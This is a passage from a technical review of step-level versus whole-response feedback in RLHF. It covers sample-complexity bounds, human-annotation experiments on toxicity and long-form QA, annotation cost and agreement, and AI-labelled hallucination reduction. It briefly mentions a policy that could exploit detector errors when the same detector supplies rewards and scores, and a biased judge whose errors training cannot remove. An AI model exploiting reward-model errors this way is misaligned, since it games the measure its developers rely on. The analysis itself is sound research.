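*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) establishes the exact power of $H$ in the number of responses needed with whole-response labels, when a response's quality is the sum of its step rewards. If totals run from 0 to $H$, these labels require on the order of $H^4C/\varepsilon^2$ responses, and no algorithm can improve on $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case. On the same scale, the bound from Jia and colleagues is $H^5$. For step labels, *Policy Finetuning* (Xie, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) had already proved matching upper and lower bounds of order $H^3$. Step labels therefore reduce the number of responses needed by a factor of $H$, which is 10 for ten-step responses and 30 for thirty-step responses, if the omitted constants are similar.

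But each of those responses needs $H$ verdicts, so $H^3$ responses with step labels use about $H^4$ verdicts, the same order as before. A developer who pays for every verdict saves on writing responses but not on judging them. An AI judge that returns all its verdicts after one reading can reduce both costs.

The two bounds also come from different hard problems. Xie and colleagues note that the main difficulty in theirs is learning how one state leads to the next, while Ren and Xie's example has no such transitions to learn. Each step in that example offers two choices, with rewards of $(1+\Delta)/2$ and $(1-\Delta)/2$, and both choices appear equally often in the data. A response with total reward $R$ receives the label $H$ with probability $R/H$ and the label 0 otherwise, so the labels are correct on average but very noisy.

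A rough calculation gives the number of responses needed. To find the better choice at one step, the learner compares the average labels of responses that made each choice. A single label has a standard deviation of about $H/2$, so with $n$ responses the comparison has a standard error of about $H/\sqrt{n}$. If the gap $\Delta$ between the choices is no larger than that, the learner often picks the wrong one and loses about $\Delta$. Over $H$ steps, these losses can total about $H^2/\sqrt{n}$. Keeping the total below $\varepsilon$ takes about $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ responses.

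If every step instead gets its own noisy label of 0 or 1, the standard deviation falls to about $1/2$, and the same calculation gives a requirement of $H^2/\varepsilon^2$. If the judge labels every step but the developer trains on only the sum, the standard deviation is about $\sqrt{H}/2$ and the requirement is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. In this example, step labels save a factor of $H^2$. Adding them up before training loses one factor of $H$, and replacing the sum with a label that can only be 0 or $H$ loses the other.

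*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives a similar figure for a different task, training a verifier to check chains of reasoning. For a chain of $n$ steps, step labels reduce the number of labelled examples needed by a factor of order $n/\ln n$, or about 6.7 for 20 steps, as long as the steps are not redundant.

Preferences between whole responses can need much more data than scores. Ren and Xie proved a bound with the same leading power of $H$, but multiplied by a factor from the Bradley-Terry model that grows with $H$. With the version of the formula given earlier, that factor is about 44,000 at $H=10$ and about 20 trillion at $H=30$. If two responses differ by 10 in total reward, the model predicts that the judge picks the better one 99.995 per cent of the time, so the judge's choices look almost the same for a gap of 10 as for a gap of 9. These are upper bounds, and typical pairs are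 closer in quality, but Jia and colleagues attribute the exponential dependence on the range of rewards to the Bradley-Terry model, not to their proof.

These results all concern a fixed collection of responses, but reinforcement learning usually has the model write new ones as it learns. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for that case that also needs only a polynomial number of whole-response labels, under its own coverage condition. The algorithm has to estimate rewards and plan at the same time, because if it fits a reward model first and then explores on that basis, it can get stuck where new responses contain no useful information. Even short responses can require many whole-response labels. The paper constructs a two-step problem in which the number of these labels grows exponentially with $d$, the number of parameters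 in the reward function, while step rewards require only about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ rounds.

### When every step has to be right

Summing the step rewards suits a list of independent facts. In the answer about gases, four of the five sentences are true, and a reader can still use those four. But one invalid step makes a whole proof invalid, so a proof's quality is closer to the product of its step rewards, where each reward is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one.

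For example, a task could have three steps with options A and B at each, where only the sequence B, A, B is correct. The table compares the labels for some of the eight possible responses.

| Response | Steps correct | Sum | All-or-nothing label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, A | None | 0 | 0 |
| A, A, A | Second | 1 | 0 |
| B, A, A | First and second | 2 | 0 |
| B, A, B | All | 3 | 1 |

Seven of the eight responses receive a zero, and each zero rules out only that exact sequence. The zeros don't distinguish B, A, A, which has one wrong step, from A, B, A, which is wrong at every step. If every step is labeled accurately, a single response is enough to find the answer, because when one option is wrong, the other must be right.

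Ren and Xie proved that this difficulty grows exponentially with the number of steps. With $H$ such steps and $n$ responses generated by coin flip, every learner has an expected shortfall of at least $\tfrac14(1 - n\,2^{1-H})$ in some version of the problem, where a perfect policy scores 1. Getting the shortfall below one eighth in every version takes more than $2^{H-2}$ responses, which is 256 for 10 steps and about 268 million for 30. A million random 30-step responses have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of containing a success.

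The next table shows how the data requirements grow with length. It leaves out constants, coverage and the factor $1/\varepsilon^2$, so only the growth along each row is meaningful. For example, the entries at 10 steps don't show that all-or-nothing labels need less data than sums.

| Labels and measure of quality | Order | $H=10$ | $H=30$ | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, sum of rewards | $H^3$ | 1,000 | 27,000 | 27 times |
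| Whole response, sum of rewards | $H^4$ | 10,000 | 810,000 | 81 times |
| Whole response, every step must be right | $2^H$ | 1,024 | 1,073,741,824 | About a million times |

In the first two rows, $\varepsilon$ stays fixed while the maximum total grows with $H$. If the developer instead sets $\varepsilon$ to a fixed percentage of the maximum, the orders fall to $H$ and $H^2$, and the growth falls to 3 times and 9 times, respectively.

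The exponential result also assumes that the model starts out guessing. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, independently, completes 30 steps without error in about 4 per cent of its attempts, or one in 24, which is enough to learn from. Step labels therefore add the most on problems far beyond the model's current ability, where all-or-nothing labels are least useful.

Even with step labels, we must choose how to combine the rewards, for example by adding or multiplying them. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, gives the example of a model with 99 per cent accuracy at each of 100 steps. It averages 99 correct steps but gets all 100 right only 37 per cent of the time, so training on the sum rewards responses that are mostly correct but still fail. Training directly on the product can make the gradient very small. If each of $H$ steps succeeds with probability $p$,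 the gradient of the product is $p^{H-1}$ times that of the sum, or about 0.006 times for $p = 0.95$ and $H = 100$. Emadi suggests starting with the sum and moving towards the product as the model improves.

### Labelling only some steps

A developer can also label a few steps and leave the rest. Emadi analyses this by asking how many final results it takes to tell whether step $t$ was good or bad. Later steps may repair an error, or they may fail for reasons of their own, and either way the final result depends less on step $t$. If at most a fraction $\eta$ of the statistical difference survives each later step, the number of responses needed is at least

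$$n \ge \frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{\,H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta^2$ now measures the difference immediately after step $t$, and $\epsilon$ is the permitted error of the test. With $\eta = 0.9$ and $\Delta^2 = 0.1$, a million final results can reveal the quality of steps up to about 110 steps before the end. With $\eta = 0.7$ the limit is about 32. Sampling many continuations from the same beginning extends it only slightly, because they tend to share errors. If their results have a correlation of 0.2, even an unlimited number of continuations is worth only five independent ones.

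A checkpoint partway through shortens the distance. If a judge assesses the work at step $u$, the exponent for an earlier step $t$ falls from $H - t$ to $u - t$. The longest stretch without a checkpoint then determines the worst case. Emadi proves that even spacing is best when every step loses information at the same rate. When the rates differ, checkpoints should be closer together where the loss is faster.

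For a 30-step response with $\eta = 0.8$, the factor is $1/\eta^L$, where $L$ is the number of steps in the longest stretch between checkpoints. With no checkpoints, $L = 30$ and the factor is about 808. Two checkpoints, after steps 10 and 20, reduce it to 9.3, and labelling every step reduces it to 1.25. Placing the two checkpoints after steps 25 and 28 instead reduces it only to 265. A few well-placed labels can therefore provide most of the benefit, but the number of labels must still grow almost in proportion to the response length $H$, on the order of $H/\log H$, to keep the data requirement polynomial. Each checkpoint must also assess all the work so far, because checking only whether sentence 20 is true may provide no information about sentence 11.

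Emadi's exponential bound is consistent with Jia and colleagues' result, because coverage gets exponentially worse with length in the processes he studies. A step whose quality barely affects the final result is hard to assess from that result, but getting it wrong also does little harm to the current success rate. The bound therefore matters more in practice if the developer wants every sentence to be true, or if later steps become reliable enough for early errors to decide the outcome.

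### Labels that are wrong on average

These theorems allow random labeling mistakes. Ren and Xie require whole-response labels to be correct only on average, and Emadi extends his analysis to checkpoints with false alarms and missed errors. None of the results covers a judge with a systematic bias, such as an AI model that consistently overrates confident sentences.

If such a judge's average reward for each step is off by up to $b$, a response's total can be off by up to $Hb$. The policy that scores best with the judge can then be worse than the truly best policy by up to $2Hb$, because the judge may overrate the first and underrate the second. For 30 steps and an error of 0.02 per step, this gap can reach 1.2 out of a maximum of 30, and collecting more responses does not reduce it.

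## What did experiments with human annotators find?

Researchers usually treat human judgement as the standard that an AI judge should match, although people make mistakes too. Experiments with human labels therefore test the effect of feedback granularity without an AI judge's errors. Only a few such experiments exist, and the models they trained are small or old by 2026 standards.

### Toxic text

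In their experiment on toxic language, Wu and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-2 large, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, that differed mainly in how often they received a reward. Both continued sentences from the web that tend to provoke toxic text. One version received a single score from the Perspective detector, which was trained on millions of human ratings, for each complete continuation. The other received a reward after every sentence. The researchers then sampled four continuations of each test prompt and recorded the toxicity of the worst one.

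| Model | Toxicity of the worst of four | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| One reward per continuation | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| One reward per sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a larger model, GPT-2 XL, so a low value suggests fluent writing. Sentence rewards reduced toxicity by 0.111, nearly twice the single reward's 0.062, with almost no loss of fluency.

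Wu and colleagues tuned the two versions separately, so their training settings also differed. The drift penalty had a weight of 0.3 with the single reward and 0.1 with sentence rewards, and a weaker penalty generally made the text less toxic but less fluent. The difference in penalty alone can't explain the result, because the model with the weaker penalty was also more fluent. A bigger limitation is that Perspective supplied both the rewards and the final scores, so a model that had learned to exploit the detector's errors would also have scored well. The continuations were also no longer than 48 tokens, which is short.

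### Long answers to factual questions

For their other experiment, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned T5-large, an older Google model, on 1,000 example answers. The model then answered about 2,850 more questions using passages from Wikipedia. Fifteen annotators, chosen from about 70 applicants, marked irrelevant text, false claims and missing information in these answers, and the researchers trained a separate reward model for each kind of error. The same annotators also compared answers in pairs, and the researchers used these preferences to train a single reward model for ordinary RLHF.

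Annotators then compared the two trained models' answers to 200 new questions. They preferred the answer from fine-grained training 61 times (30.5 per cent) and the answer from preference training 49 times (24.5 per cent), with 90 ties. Two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about 30 per cent of the time. There is stronger evidence that fine-grained training made answers more complete, with 39 wins, 19 losses and 142 ties. Equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven only about 1 per cent of the time. Fine-grained training also led to fewer false sentences and less irrelevant text. Preference training reduced false sentences too, but it made the answers more irrelevant and repetitive than before.

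The reward model for completeness picked the more complete of two answers 70.9 per cent of the time, while the one for overall preference matched the annotators' choice only 57.2 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Wu and colleagues take this as support for the idea that whole answers are harder to judge than single qualities. They may well be right, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the researchers generated the completeness comparisons automatically instead of collecting them from annotators. They checked which passage sentences each answer drew on and how well these matched the sentences behind a corrected answer. A fixed rule like this produces more consistent labels than people do, which makes them easier to predict. The factuality model scored 77.8 per cent, but about 68 per cent of the sentences in its training data were free of factual errors,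 so a model that called every sentence correct would have scored around 68.

A more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better language model. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained T5 models of three sizes on the same questions, using reward models taken from different points in their training. The best answers came from T5 models trained with moderately accurate reward models, not the most accurate ones. They graded the answers with other reward models rather than with people, so this is weak evidence, but it's a reason not to assume that the gap between 57.2 and 70.9 per cent led to a gap in the quality of the answers.

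Wu and colleagues also removed one reward model at a time. The table shows the share of text that the reward models classified as free of each error, the average completeness score, and the answer length relative to answers from the model trained with all three.

| Rewards used | Relevant parts of sentences | Factually correct sentences | Completeness score | Relative length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
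| None (starting model) | 51.4% | 73.5% | 0.065 | 95 |
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.266 | 100 |
| All but relevance | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.742 | 176 |
| All but factuality | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.177 | 77 |
| All but completeness | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.123 | 92 |

When trained without the relevance reward, the model copied long stretches of the passages, so its answers were very complete but mostly irrelevant. Without the factuality reward, it answered briefly, ignored the passages and made more false claims than before training. The rewards conflict, so the developer has to decide how much weight to give each, whereas an annotator who picks the better of two answers makes that trade-off without anyone having to set a number. Raising the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4 shortened the answers by about a third and lowered the share of sentences classed as correct from 86 to 76 per cent.

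The design can't show how much of the benefit came from locating errors, because the fine-grained version didn't only give rewards in more places than preference training. It also had separate rewards for separate qualities, different labels and its own training settings. It would have helped to test a version that totalled the marks for each kind of error and gave those totals as rewards at the end of the answer, and another that rewarded each sentence without distinguishing kinds of error. The reward for completeness covered the whole answer, so it didn't locate errors. Yet completeness improved over preference training, and it fell by more than half when the researchers removed that reward. At least some of the benefit therefore seems to come from separating the criteria.

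### Rewriting what people disliked

In the experiment by CH-Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, answered demanding questions about restaurant reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and research papers. Four annotators read two responses to each question, highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons and chose the better response. They marked 1,303 disliked passages in 277 responses, or 4.7 per response. Together with 145 liked passages, these cover about 115,000 words. Each passage therefore averages roughly 79 words, or several sentences, which is coarser than the word "span" suggests.

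The same Llama model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, with the marks, the reasons and the source document in its prompt. CH-Wang and colleagues trained the model on different kinds of preference pairs and had people compare the results. They turned these comparisons into Elo ratings, as used in chess.

| Training | Preference pairs | Human Elo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1383 |
| Imitation of the full rewrites | 0 | 1377 |
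| Two ordinary responses, ranked by an annotator | 277 | 1465 |
| Original against a version with one passage rewritten | 277 | 1525 |
| Original against the full rewrite | 277 | 1612 |
| Each version against the next, sampled | 277 | 1620 |
| Each version against the next, all pairs | 1,303 | 1634 |

The model trained on the full set of stepwise edits scored 169 points higher than the one trained on ordinary preferences, so people would be expected to prefer it about 73 per cent of the time. Full rewrites account for 147 of those points. Pairing an original with its full rewrite gives the training algorithm two complete responses and a winner, with no marks and no separate credit for each edit, so most of the gain comes from having a better response to learn from. Two responses that a model writes independently each have their own faults and differ in many ways unrelated to quality. A rewrite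 keeps much of the original and changes the parts that someone objected to, so more of the difference between the two responses is worth learning.

Splitting the rewrite into steps added 22 points, equivalent to winning about 53 per cent of comparisons. This difference is not statistically significant, as the 95 per cent interval runs from full rewrites being 155 points worse to 52 points better. Even the advantage over ordinary preferences is barely significant, with an interval from 4 to 247 points. The human test used 40 prompts and 263 comparisons across seven models, or about a dozen comparisons for each pair of models. A larger test with an AI judge gave similar ratings of 1376 for ordinary preferences, 1617 for full rewrites and 1629 for stepwise edits.

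The models trained on rewrites also had an advantage over the model trained on ordinary preferences, because they had first learned to imitate the rewrites. Imitation alone did not improve the rating, so this probably matters little. It's harder to know what the marks contributed, because CH-Wang and colleagues did not test a version in which Llama rewrote its responses without them, or with only a general comment on the whole response. Some of the gain might have been possible without asking anyone to locate faults.

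An earlier experiment on models that describe images had a similar result. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, asked people to correct false segments in about 1,400 responses, which averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections. They trained on pairs of original and corrected responses with a version of DPO that gave the corrected tokens five times the weight of the others. Human checkers found false claims in 109 of the starting model's 146 test responses. Fine-tuning on an existing set of questions about images reduced this to 95, ordinary DPO on the corrected pairs reduced it to 84, and the extra weight on the corrected tokens reduced it to 81. Only the extra weight uses the location of the corrections, and its improvement of three responses is too small to rule out chance.

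Yu and colleagues also found that 200 of their corrected responses reduced false claims about as much as roughly ten times as many rankings of whole responses. The rankings came from another project, so differences in data quality, as well as the form of the feedback, may have affected the result. Marks can also help without corrections. Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023), in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, collected 16,000 fine-grained annotations of image descriptions. Training on them cut the rate of false claims by 41 per cent, and using them to build a reward model that picked the best of several descriptions cut it by 55 per cent. Both figures are relative to the original model, so they show that the marks were useful but not that they were better than preferences.

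### When more detail made the reward model worse

*Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested feedback on AI-generated images and got a less favourable result. Nine people had rated their satisfaction with each of about 5,000 images. The coarse reward model learned to predict the average rating directly. The fine-grained model first predicted up to twelve attributes, such as whether the image was distorted or showed the objects in the prompt, and then combined them to predict the same rating. These attributes described the image as a whole and didn't mark where a problem occurred. The attribute labels came from AI models, so only the overall ratings were human.

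The coarse model predicted people's ratings of new images better than the fine-grained model, even when both learned from the same number of images. Its advantage was larger on a fixed budget. If every label costs the same, 1,300 labels cover overall ratings of 1,300 images, or an overall rating and twelve attributes for each of 100 images. In a separate test, the researchers used the two reward models to choose among new images and asked people which choice they preferred. The coarse model's large advantage in predicting ratings disappeared in this test. People preferred the coarse model's choice 25.6 per cent of the time and the fine-grained model's 24.9 per cent, and were unsure in the other 49.5 per cent.

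To find out why, Collins and colleagues replaced the human ratings with an artificial rule that rated an image good or bad according to three attributes: whether it was photorealistic, visually compelling or chaotic. The fine-grained model did better than the coarse one when it learned those three attributes. Adding other attributes made little difference, but leaving out the right ones made it much worse. This fits the model's design, since its final score ignores anything people care about that isn't on the list of attributes. Collins and colleagues also suspect that the AI labels contained errors and that the method of combining attributes was too simple. Detailed labels are a poor choice for a developer who doesn't know which qualities lie behind people's overall judgement. Checking each sentence for factual errors has less of this problem, because the developer has already decided that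 truth matters.

### What the labels cost

In the two main experiments on text, marking errors took little more time than comparing responses. Wu and colleagues paid about \$1.65 per question for either kind of feedback. CH-Wang and colleagues' full procedure, which included choosing a preferred response, took 455 seconds per pair of responses, 9 per cent more than the 419 seconds for the choice alone. Annotators already have to read both responses closely and find their faults to compare them, so writing the faults down adds little time. Writing a good answer takes much longer, about 15 minutes for the questions that Wu and colleagues used. Their fine-grained training nevertheless produced fewer factual errors than training on human-written answers to every question.

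Checking every unit against a long source takes a long time. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) had people judge whether summaries were faithful to short stories of about 5,000 words and to biomedical papers. Annotators needed about 41 seconds for each clause of a story summary, so a typical summary of 227 words, with perhaps 20 to 30 clauses, would take roughly 13 to 20 minutes. Judging a random half of the clauses produced much the same ranking of summaries, but the spread between annotators' scores grew by 30 to 40 per cent.

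Judging criteria separately can also take longer. In the image comparisons by Collins and colleagues, people took 53 seconds to give an overall preference and 186 seconds in total to compare the same kind of images on eight attributes in separate tasks. The time per attribute ranged from 13 seconds for "funny" to 56 for "distorted".

### How far annotators agree

Annotators often agree more when they are asked finer questions. Krishna and colleagues collected ratings of whole summaries and judgments of each clause for the same 120 summaries. On a 100-point scale, different annotators' scores had an average standard deviation of 14.0 when they rated whole summaries and 7.8 when their scores were calculated from clause judgments. Part of the difference arises because random mistakes on single clauses tend to cancel out in an average, which is itself an advantage of asking many small questions.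 Both methods ranked the summarising systems in the same order.

Even one person's overall preferences are unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose between pairs of responses, then chose again three days later without seeing their earlier answers. They favoured the same response in 68.0 per cent of 75 comparisons, and slight preferences were less stable than strong ones. This inconsistency puts a low limit on how accurate a reward model trained on such choices can be.

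The studies report agreement as either the percentage of the time annotators gave the same answer or as kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Judgement | Source | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Does this sentence contain a factual error? | Wu and colleagues | 92% |
| Is the answer complete? | Wu and colleagues | 85% |
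| Is this part of a sentence irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent? | Wu and colleagues | 83% |
| Does the source support this clause? | Krishna and colleagues | Kappa 0.74 (stories), 0.53 (biomedical papers) |
| Which of two responses is better? | CH-Wang and colleagues | Kappa 0.47 |
| Which is better, asked again after three days? | *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 68% |
| Exactly which words are at fault? | Wu and colleagues | Low |
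| Exactly which words do you like or dislike? | CH-Wang and colleagues | Negligible |

Percentage agreement overstates reliability when one label is much more common than the other. Annotators called 75 per cent of answers incomplete, so two people labelling at random in that proportion would agree 62.5 per cent of the time. Agreement of 85 per cent therefore corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6. That is still above the 0.47 for overall preferences, though the tasks and annotators differed. Wu and colleagues say that their annotators agreed more on each kind of error than on preferences, but they give no figure for agreement on preferences.

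Smaller units increase agreement between annotators only up to a point. Agreement is high for sentences and clauses but drops sharply for exact words. Wu and colleagues therefore converted each highlighted span into a judgment of the sentence, or part of a sentence, that contained it. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that low overlap may not mean disagreement. Their annotators weren't asked to mark every fault, so one might skip a passage that another marked and still accept the criticism. A developer who treats all unmarked text as good during training will therefore reward faults that the annotator left out.

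Missing content is also hard to mark precisely. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compares error marks from people and four language models on the same translations. People agreed with one another on the marked spans significantly better than the models agreed with people, but both marked omissions poorly. Annotators can agree fairly well that something is missing, as they did for Wu and colleagues, without agreeing on what it is or where it belongs.

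Agreement also depends on who the annotators are. Krishna and colleagues tested crowdworkers with strong approval ratings on clauses, half of which contained planted errors. The crowdworkers were right 62 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50, and had a kappa of 0.15. Freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.71.

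## Does AI feedback that locates errors reduce them more than whole-response feedback?

Most experiments with human annotators used no more than a few thousand marked responses, because close reading takes time. AI models can mark errors in far more text. Much of the research on AI-marked errors is about models that describe images, where a hallucination is a claim that the image doesn't support. A checker can often test such a claim by looking in the image for the object it mentions.

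### Rewriting the errors that a detector finds

Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, used AI models for every step from labelling to correction. GPT-4 and its image-reading version, GPT-4V, checked responses sentence by sentence and recorded the kind of error in each false sentence, its severity from 1 (minor) to 3 (major), and their reasons. For image descriptions, GPT-4 relied on existing human annotations of the objects in each picture, so people still supplied part of the evidence. The researchers then trained an open model on these labels to detect errors. Another open model, LLaVA-1.5-13B, used the detector's findings to rewrite each faulty response, and the original and the rewrite formed a preference pair for DPO.

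The table shows two measures from different tests. The first is the share of descriptions that mention at least one object not in the image. The second, coverage, is the share of an image's objects that the description mentions.

| Training | Descriptions with an invented object | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (LLaVA-1.5) | 46.3% | 51.0% |
| Rewrites without the detector's findings | 42.1% | 52.1% |
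| Coarse feedback from GPT-4V | 17.0% | 53.6% |
| Rewrites with the detector's findings | 6.7% | 47.8% |
| The same, weighted by severity | 5.3% | 47.3% |

Rewriting removed most of the errors when it used the detector's findings, but barely helped without them. This is good evidence that locating errors improves the training data. CH-Wang and colleagues did not make this comparison in their experiment with human marks. But the detector also gave the kind of error and a reason, so location may not explain all of the improvement.

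The comparison with coarse feedback is harder to interpret. The model trained on coarse feedback made more errors than the one trained on located errors, but it also described more of each image. The coarse feedback came from GPT-4V instead of the trained detector, and the responses in the pairs may have differed too.

The labels in this system cover single sentences, but the credit doesn't. Xiao and colleagues average the severity scores of a response's sentences, counting correct sentences as zero, and use the average $S$ to weight the rejected response in the DPO loss:

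$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y^+) - S\,h(y^-)]\big)$$

As before, $h$ measures how much more likely a response has become since training began. If the error about carbon dioxide counts as major, the five-sentence answer about gases has $S = 3/5 = 0.6$. A major error in the first sentence instead would also give 0.6, so the loss doesn't depend on where the error is.

The weight also has a side effect on an opening that both responses share. In ordinary DPO, the terms for that opening cancel. Here $(1 - S)\,h$ remains, so with $S = 0.6$ training makes the three correct opening sentences more likely. With an average severity above 1, training makes a shared opening less likely, even if it is entirely true.

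Severity weighting lowered the share of descriptions with an invented object by only 1.4 points more than ordinary DPO did on the same pairs. But Xiao and colleagues put the cost of 16,000 pairs at \$600, compared with \$1,600 using GPT-4V and \$4,800 using human annotators.

### A second look at severity

In *Beyond Seeing*, Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 on 8,386 preference pairs released from that project. They compared ordinary DPO, the severity weighting above, and a margin variant, which requires a larger gap between the two responses when the rejected one contains severe errors. For the margin variant, AI judges also screened the pairs before training.

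| Training | Descriptions with an invented object | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.00% | 51.7% |
| Ordinary DPO | 37.67% | 49.9% |
| Severity-weighted DPO | 38.00% | 50.0% |
| Margin, pairs judged without examples | 36.00% | 49.6% |
| Margin, pairs judged with two examples | 40.33% | 50.4% |

Researchers often call the first measure "sentence-level" hallucination, although it counts whole descriptions. The percentages fit a test of 300 descriptions. If that was the size, 113 descriptions contained an invented object after ordinary DPO, compared with 114 after severity weighting and 108 after the better margin variant. Nobody repeated the training with different random seeds, so gaps this small could easily be chance. On a second hallucination measure, severity weighting did slightly better than ordinary DPO and both margin variants did slightly worse.

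The margin could have had very little effect. In Alqahtani and colleagues' settings, the most severe error shifts the number inside $\sigma$ by 0.05, which makes the first update from that pair about 2.5 per cent stronger. Any real advantage of the margin variant therefore probably came from changes to the pairs.

Those changes depended heavily on how the researchers instructed the judges. Two small commercial models, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini, checked whether each rewrite was a clear improvement, and a pair passed if either approved. Both rejected 568 pairs (6.8 per cent) when given only the criteria, and 1,254 (15.0 per cent) when also given two worked examples. LLaVA tried to repair the rejected rewrites, and a third judge approved 244 repairs in the first case and 746 in the second. The stricter screening produced the worse model. No person checked whether the rejections were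 correct.

All of these versions used pairs built from located errors, so the experiment doesn't test whether locating errors works better than coarse feedback. It does suggest that adding severity to the loss makes little difference once the pairs contain corrections. Ordinary DPO cut the share of faulty descriptions by 29 per cent in this experiment, compared with 86 per cent in the original work. Alqahtani and colleagues scored their models locally and warn against comparing the results with published ones, so the reason for the gap is unknown.

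### Fewer errors or fewer claims?

Coverage fell in both projects, so some of the drop in errors may have come from responses containing less information. Long and colleagues designed their subsentence credit to prevent this.

The researchers used Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, to label images rather than responses. For each of 5,000 images, it labeled whether each of 160 kinds of object was present, producing 800,000 labels. The researchers chose these kinds from objects that the model they planned to train often mentioned. During training, a program looks up each object in a table of these labels, so no judge has to read the new descriptions.

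For each kind of object, people checked a random sample of 30 verdicts. If they found an error, the researchers rewrote the judge's instructions, had it label the images again and drew another 30, until a sample contained no errors. This check is useful but fairly weak, because a label that is wrong 5 per cent of the time passes any one round with a probability of 21 per cent. Also, 76 of the 160 objects appear in fewer than 100 images, so 30 verdicts drawn evenly across the images would include, on average, less than one image that contains the object, and would rarely reveal that the judge had missed one. The judge also had instructions to answer "unsupported" when unsure, so a real but blurry object can count as invented.

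The reward rule has four outcomes under the settings Long and colleagues used. Suppose an image shows a dog on a sofa and no cat.

| Part of the description | Reason | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| "A dog lies on a sofa," | At least one new object, all present | +1 |
| "next to a cat," | An absent object | −1 |
| "which feels very peaceful," | No object to check | −0.1 |
| "and the dog is asleep." | Only an object already mentioned | 0 |

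The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with this rule and with several whole-response methods. They scored descriptions by the harmonic mean of coverage and the share of mentioned objects that are present, so a model can't score well if it neglects either one. GRPO and two of its variants, Dr. GRPO and DAPO, used the same object labels but gave every token in a description the same advantage. DPO used preference pairs that Qwen3.6-27B labelled.

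| Training | AMBER images | COCO images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 73.2 |
| DPO | 77.7 | 74.8 |
| GRPO | 69.9 | 66.5 |
| Dr. GRPO | 68.3 | 65.1 |
| DAPO | 61.1 | 51.8 |
| Subsentence credit | 82.8 | 79.6 |

Training with GRPO or its variants made the model worse. If GRPO's error rate was no higher than the untrained model's, its score of 69.9 implies coverage of about 54 or 55 per cent, down from 64. This drop is consistent with a separate count by an AI judge, in which the untrained model stated about 42 facts per response when asked for detailed descriptions, the GRPO model 32 and the DAPO model 24.

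On AMBER, subsentence credit led the model to mention more real objects at almost the same error rate. Coverage rose from 64.0 to 73.2 per cent, while the share of mentioned objects that were absent went from 4.9 to 4.8 per cent. On COCO images, scored with the larger list of objects, coverage rose from 50.5 to 69.6 per cent and the error rate fell from 11.8 to 9.4 per cent.

It is unclear whether credit granularity explains the difference in results, because the reward and the baseline may also have differed. Long and colleagues state that the online methods differed only in how they computed advantages, but they don't specify how they combined the object labels into a single reward for GRPO. If that reward ignored coverage, GRPO training gave the model no incentive to preserve it. The subsentence method also omits GRPO's baseline, the group average.

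In a further experiment, a whole-response reward that penalised only the hallucination rate reduced it to 4 per cent, but coverage collapsed. A whole-response reward based on the combined score, which includes coverage, led the model to mention more real objects, but its hallucination rate rose to 17 per cent. Adding coverage to the whole-response reward therefore stopped the model from saying less but did not keep the extra claims accurate. Subsentence credit raised coverage while keeping the hallucination rate under control. Credit for each single object was also unstable, with coverage and hallucinations both rising. A cleaner test would average each description's subsentence scores and give every token that average.

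The labels mattered at least as much as the credit rule. Long and colleagues also trained a model with subsentence credit on COCO's original annotations, which cover about half as many of the objects the model mentions as the AI labels do. Its error and coverage rates on AMBER correspond to a combined score of 78.1, only 1.6 points above the untrained model. Using the fuller AI labels added another 4.7 points. But the model trained with GRPO on the same AI labels got worse, so neither fuller labels nor subsentence credit seems sufficient alone.

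Changes to the reward rule had smaller effects. On MMHal-Bench, which asks questions about images, the model hallucinated in 39.6 per cent of answers before training and 33.3 per cent after. The trained model's rate stayed at 33.3 per cent when true objects could offset an invented one, but was 34.4 per cent without the small penalty for parts without objects and 37.5 per cent when repeated objects earned full reward. These figures are consistent with a test of 96 questions, where 33.3 and 34.4 per cent differ by one answer, so only the repetition rule has much support. With a newer model, Qwen3-VL, subsentence credit raised the AMBER score from 76.0 to 78.8, less than half the gain for Qwen2.5-VL.

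### Edited text and token rewards

In *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) separated the benefit of better preference pairs from the benefit of assigning credit to smaller parts of a text response. Anthropic's Claude-2 made small edits to the weaker response in each pair of an existing dataset, and the original and edited versions formed a new pair. The researchers assumed that every edit was an improvement.

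The reward model scores every token, and the average is the score of the response. Since the two versions of a response share most of their words, the difference between their averages comes mainly from the words that Claude-2 changed. The model can therefore learn which words to reward without word-by-word labels. PPO then used the token scores as rewards.

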